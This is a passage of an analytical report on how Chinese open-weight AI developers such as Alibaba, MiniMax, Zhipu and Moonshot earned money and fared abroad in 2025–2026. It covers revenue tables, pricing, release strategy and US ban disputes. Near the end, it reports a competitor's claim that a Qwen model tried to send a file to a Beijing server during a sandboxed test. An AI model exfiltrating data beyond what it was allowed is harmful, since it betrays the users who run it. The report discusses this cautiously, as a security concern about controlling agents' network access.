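Singapore's SEA-LION is an example of a real link to an open model, documented by both its developer and Alibaba. AI Singapore, the national AI programme, had built earlier work on Meta's models. TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025) reports that it switched to Alibaba's Qwen for version 4. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba’s Qwen Powers AI Singapore’s latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025) identifies the base model as Qwen3-32B.

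Such a project would want a free model because the developer has already done most of the training. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, and the Singapore version added 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages, about 0.3 percent as many. AI Singapore contributed regional data and ran the evaluation, in which the new model came first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. In November 2026 the People's Daily attributed the 36 trillion tokens to SEA-LION, which greatly overstates the size of the Singaporean project and understates Alibaba's contribution.

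AI Singapore has stayed with Qwen. According to its model card, AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* is based on the newer Qwen3.6-27B and funded by Singapore's National Research Foundation. Choosing the same supplier again is better evidence than the first choice, because by then the engineers knew the model's faults and could have gone back to an American one.

It is less clear what Alibaba earns from this. The company gave technical support and gained a respected government user. Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model* mentions that version 4 performs better on consumer-grade hardware, which means many users won't need to rent Alibaba's servers. SEA-LION wouldn't raise China's download share either, because the method behind the 17.1 percent would count its downloads as Singapore's.

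### How a company earns from a model it gives away

A download by itself brings the developer no money. Jiang Xingqun, co-chief technology officer of the display maker BOE, told the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV in *开源共享赋能创新 中国AI智惠世界* (2026) that one advantage of building on an open model was cost, "because it's free". BOE runs its version inside its own network, so the original developer gets neither a fee nor BOE's data.

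Developers earn money mainly through hosted access, running the model on their own or rented servers and charging customers for each token they send and receive. This works because the largest open models are free to download but expensive to run. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of 30 Nvidia H100 chips, and it would make little sense for a small company with occasional questions to buy that much hardware. Alibaba charged overseas users $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, somewhat more than it charged in China (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*).

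Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other cloud companies can usually host the model and keep the revenue. Developers limit this loss by selling access before they publish the weights. Alibaba opened paid access to Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August and promised the weights for the following week. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July and published the weights on 27 July. CCTV reports that within 48 hours of the launch, demand had nearly reached the capacity of Moonshot's servers and the company had to stop accepting new consumer subscriptions. Moonshot was selling about as much as it could serve before anyone could download the model, so it probably lost little by publishing the weights.

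A company can also charge for adapting a model to a customer's data and installing it on the customer's machines. This suits banks and government offices, but each job takes staff time, and a capable customer can do the work itself once the weights are public. A developer can also put its model into its own subscription apps. The app can be closed even if the model is open, and most users won't know or care which model it runs.

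### What the accounts show

At the start of the year, Zhipu and MiniMax had different strategies. Citing their prospectuses, Cheng described Zhipu as selling models and infrastructure to enterprises and governments, and MiniMax as making consumer applications such as video and voice generators. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu earned only 11.6 percent of its revenue abroad. Most of that, about 17.9 million yuan ($2.5 million), came from Southeast Asia.

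By mid-2026 both companies had changed a great deal, and in the same direction:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, total revenue | $30.4 million | $116.6 million |
| MiniMax, from outside mainland China | $21.9 million (71.8%) | $70.8 million (60.8%) |
| MiniMax, model access and business services | $9.2 million (30.3%) | $73.9 million (63.4%) |
| MiniMax, its own apps | $21.2 million (69.7%) | $42.6 million (36.6%) |
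| Zhipu, total revenue | about 191 million yuan | 954 million yuan |
| Zhipu, model access | 29.1 million yuan (15.2%) | 825 million yuan (86.5%) |
| Zhipu, general models on customers' own machines | 148 million yuan | 67 million yuan |

*MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* (卜), the source of the MiniMax figures, describes the company as turning from an application company into a platform for model capabilities, nearly the reverse of the move from models to applications that Wei described. Revenue from its apps still doubled, so MiniMax hasn't abandoned them, but they accounted for only a quarter of the company's growth.

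MiniMax's foreign revenue more than tripled, which supports Wei's broader claim that Chinese AI companies are expanding abroad. The table doesn't show what the foreign customers bought, but even if all app revenue came from abroad, at least $28 million of the $70.8 million in foreign revenue, or about 40 percent, must have come from model access and business services. The true share is probably higher, since Chinese users pay for the apps too.

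Revenue in China grew even faster, so the foreign share fell by 11 points. The amounts are also small. MiniMax's foreign revenue, if doubled to approximate a full year, would equal about 0.1% of the 900 billion yuan that Wei gives for China's AI industry in 2024.

Zhipu's results are even more lopsided. 李 reports in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* that the company describes its plan as selling first models, then calls to models, then subscriptions, and eventually completed tasks. In 2026 it was still mostly selling calls and subscriptions. Its business agents, the product closest to Wei's "applications", brought in 55.6 million yuan, four times as much as a year earlier but less than 6 percent of revenue.

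Zhipu's income from general models installed on customers' own machines fell by more than half. Free weights may be part of the reason, because a customer can install one of Zhipu's GLM models without paying. But the company was also focusing on cloud services, and customers may have found those easier. Zhipu roughly doubled its average price for model access during the year while use grew more than fortyfold, so customers were evidently willing to pay for models from a company that also gives models away. If downloads helped bring those customers in, this is the best commercial argument for Wei's account. Zhipu could test this by checking how many of its paying users had downloaded GLM first.

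Neither company has made the business profitable yet. MiniMax spent 82 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue and lost $358 million in the half-year. Zhipu's gross margin on model access rose from just below zero to 24.6 percent, but the company lost 2.07 billion yuan, mostly because it spent more than twice its revenue on research.

MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, gave a much more favorable figure in August, when he said that annual recurring revenue had passed $800 million, according to 第一财经's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026). Yan said businesses supplied about 80 percent of it, up from about 30 percent a year earlier. Annual recurring revenue projects current subscriptions and usage over a year, so it is not money the company has already earned. The higher business share suggests that the shift toward business customers sped up over the summer.

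MiniMax published an open video model, H3, on 31 July. 财经网's *MiniMax B 端收入增7倍 公司半年收入达去年全年1.5倍* (2026), a text supplied by the company, reports more than 24 million downloads in the model's first month. Those downloads can't explain the revenue in the table, which only covers the period to the end of June. They may bring in customers later, and the accounts for the second half of the year will be a better test of that.

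The accounts are rather more consistent with Wei's other claim, about the shift from single-purpose apps to industry packages. MiniMax has moved from apps toward a platform, and Zhipu has begun to sell agents, but software for particular industries is still mostly missing from their revenue. Other companies may well sell more of it, since Zhipu and MiniMax are model developers and the firms that equip factories and cities report their income separately, if at all.

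### Open and closed releases in 2026

Chinese companies published more and larger open models after January, which suggests that applications were not replacing open releases. DeepSeek released the final versions of V4-Flash and V4-Pro on 31 July and 13 August. Moonshot published Kimi K3, then the largest open model in the world at 2.8 trillion parameters, and also released a technical report and three of its training methods. In November it released the full weights of K3.1 Pro, which the People's Daily called the largest open model in the world. The number of open Qwen models grew from over 400 in April to more than 460 in August, according to *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) and a report by the Chinese model-sharing site ModelScope.

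The ModelScope report *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also describes the relationship differently from Wei. It calls "application + technology" a dual engine for Chinese developers abroad, with both running at once. Alibaba helped to found ModelScope, so the report is hardly neutral about open models, but its description fits the events of 2026 better than a sequence of stages does.

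The important exception was Alibaba, whose models had contributed most to China's lead in total downloads. On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max and kept the weights closed. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that Alibaba would offer the flagship only through its own services and that smaller models in the series would follow soon. CCTV had described the same practice in August, telling viewers that many teams were selling their strongest model as a closed product and opening an older or lighter one to keep their influence.

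Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presents the decision as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. Qwen3.8-Max did have open weights, but Alibaba had already kept Qwen 3 Max closed in September 2025. This back-and-forth looks more like an ongoing debate over commercial strategy than a steady retreat from openness.

Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for the closed Qwen4-Max, a quarter less than it charged overseas users for the open Qwen3.8-Max. Closing the model makes Alibaba its only seller, but that is worth less when good open models are available. Customers have a free alternative as long as Moonshot keeps publishing its best model, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2 on Terminal-Bench, one coding test that Stan cites, compared with 48.5 for Qwen4-Max.

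### Limits and distrust abroad

Kimi K3's success also led to the most serious threat yet to Chinese open models in the United States. 华侨网's *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普：別封殺中國開源AI模型* (2026) reports that on 22 July Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government had found traces of American models in Chinese ones, and did not rule out sanctions.

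Several researchers doubted the charge because Moonshot launched K3 about two weeks after Fable returned to public use on 1 July. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, said that distillation alone couldn't have produced such a model in that time. The timing is good evidence against the accusation about Fable, but Moonshot could still have used earlier American models.

Nearly 200 American startups and organisations, including the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, wrote to President Trump the same day to oppose a ban on Chinese open models. IT之家's *200家硅谷初创联名反对白宫政府封禁中国开源AI模型* (2026) reports their argument that a ban would not stop the models from spreading, because companies outside the United States would still have them. They argue that it would raise costs only for American startups, which the letter calls a "tax on intelligence". The signatories asked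 for continued access to Qwen 3.8 and Kimi K3. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) also reports their warning that a ban would put hundreds of startups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic.

The startups' dependence on Chinese open models seems real, although they want to keep a cheap supply and some could move to American open models at a higher cost or with worse results. Internet Law Review's *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026) reports that nearly half of the startups surveyed had built products directly on Chinese open models. It is harder to call this a success for Chinese applications, because the products belong to American companies. That ownership is why those companies were willing to defend the models.

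The letter from larger companies two days later defended open weights in general as a basis for American leadership. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. They conceded "real and distinct risks", chiefly that nobody can recall a model after its release. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, describes the letter as a warning against driving more users to Chinese systems. Only the startups asked to keep the Chinese models, although Internet Law Review treats the two letters as joint opposition to banning models by country of origin.

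Chinese state media used the dispute to their advantage. On 10 August the People's Daily cited the startups' letter in its He Yin column, *开放共赢是人工智能发展的必由之路* (2026), and wrote that Chinese open models were becoming a necessity rather than an option for many overseas developers. The startups' reliance on the models is better evidence for that than a download count.

In October, Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Alibaba, made a new security complaint. It said that the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment, Stan reports. One test by a competitor doesn't show that the behaviour was deliberate or common, but it weakens the usual assurance that data stay private when a company runs an open model on its own machines. That assurance holds for a model that only answers questions. An agent with access to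 files and the internet can send data out wherever it runs, so the company also has to control the agent's network connections.

Governments can fairly easily keep Chinese apps and hosted services out of public offices or regulated industries, because the customer's data go to the supplier, but it would be much harder to remove model weights that thousands of companies have already copied. Since developers earn money from the apps and hosted services but nothing from the copies, a country could block most of a Chinese developer's income without much reducing the use of its models. MiniMax, which earned three-fifths of its revenue outside mainland China in early 2026, has a lot to lose from such restrictions.
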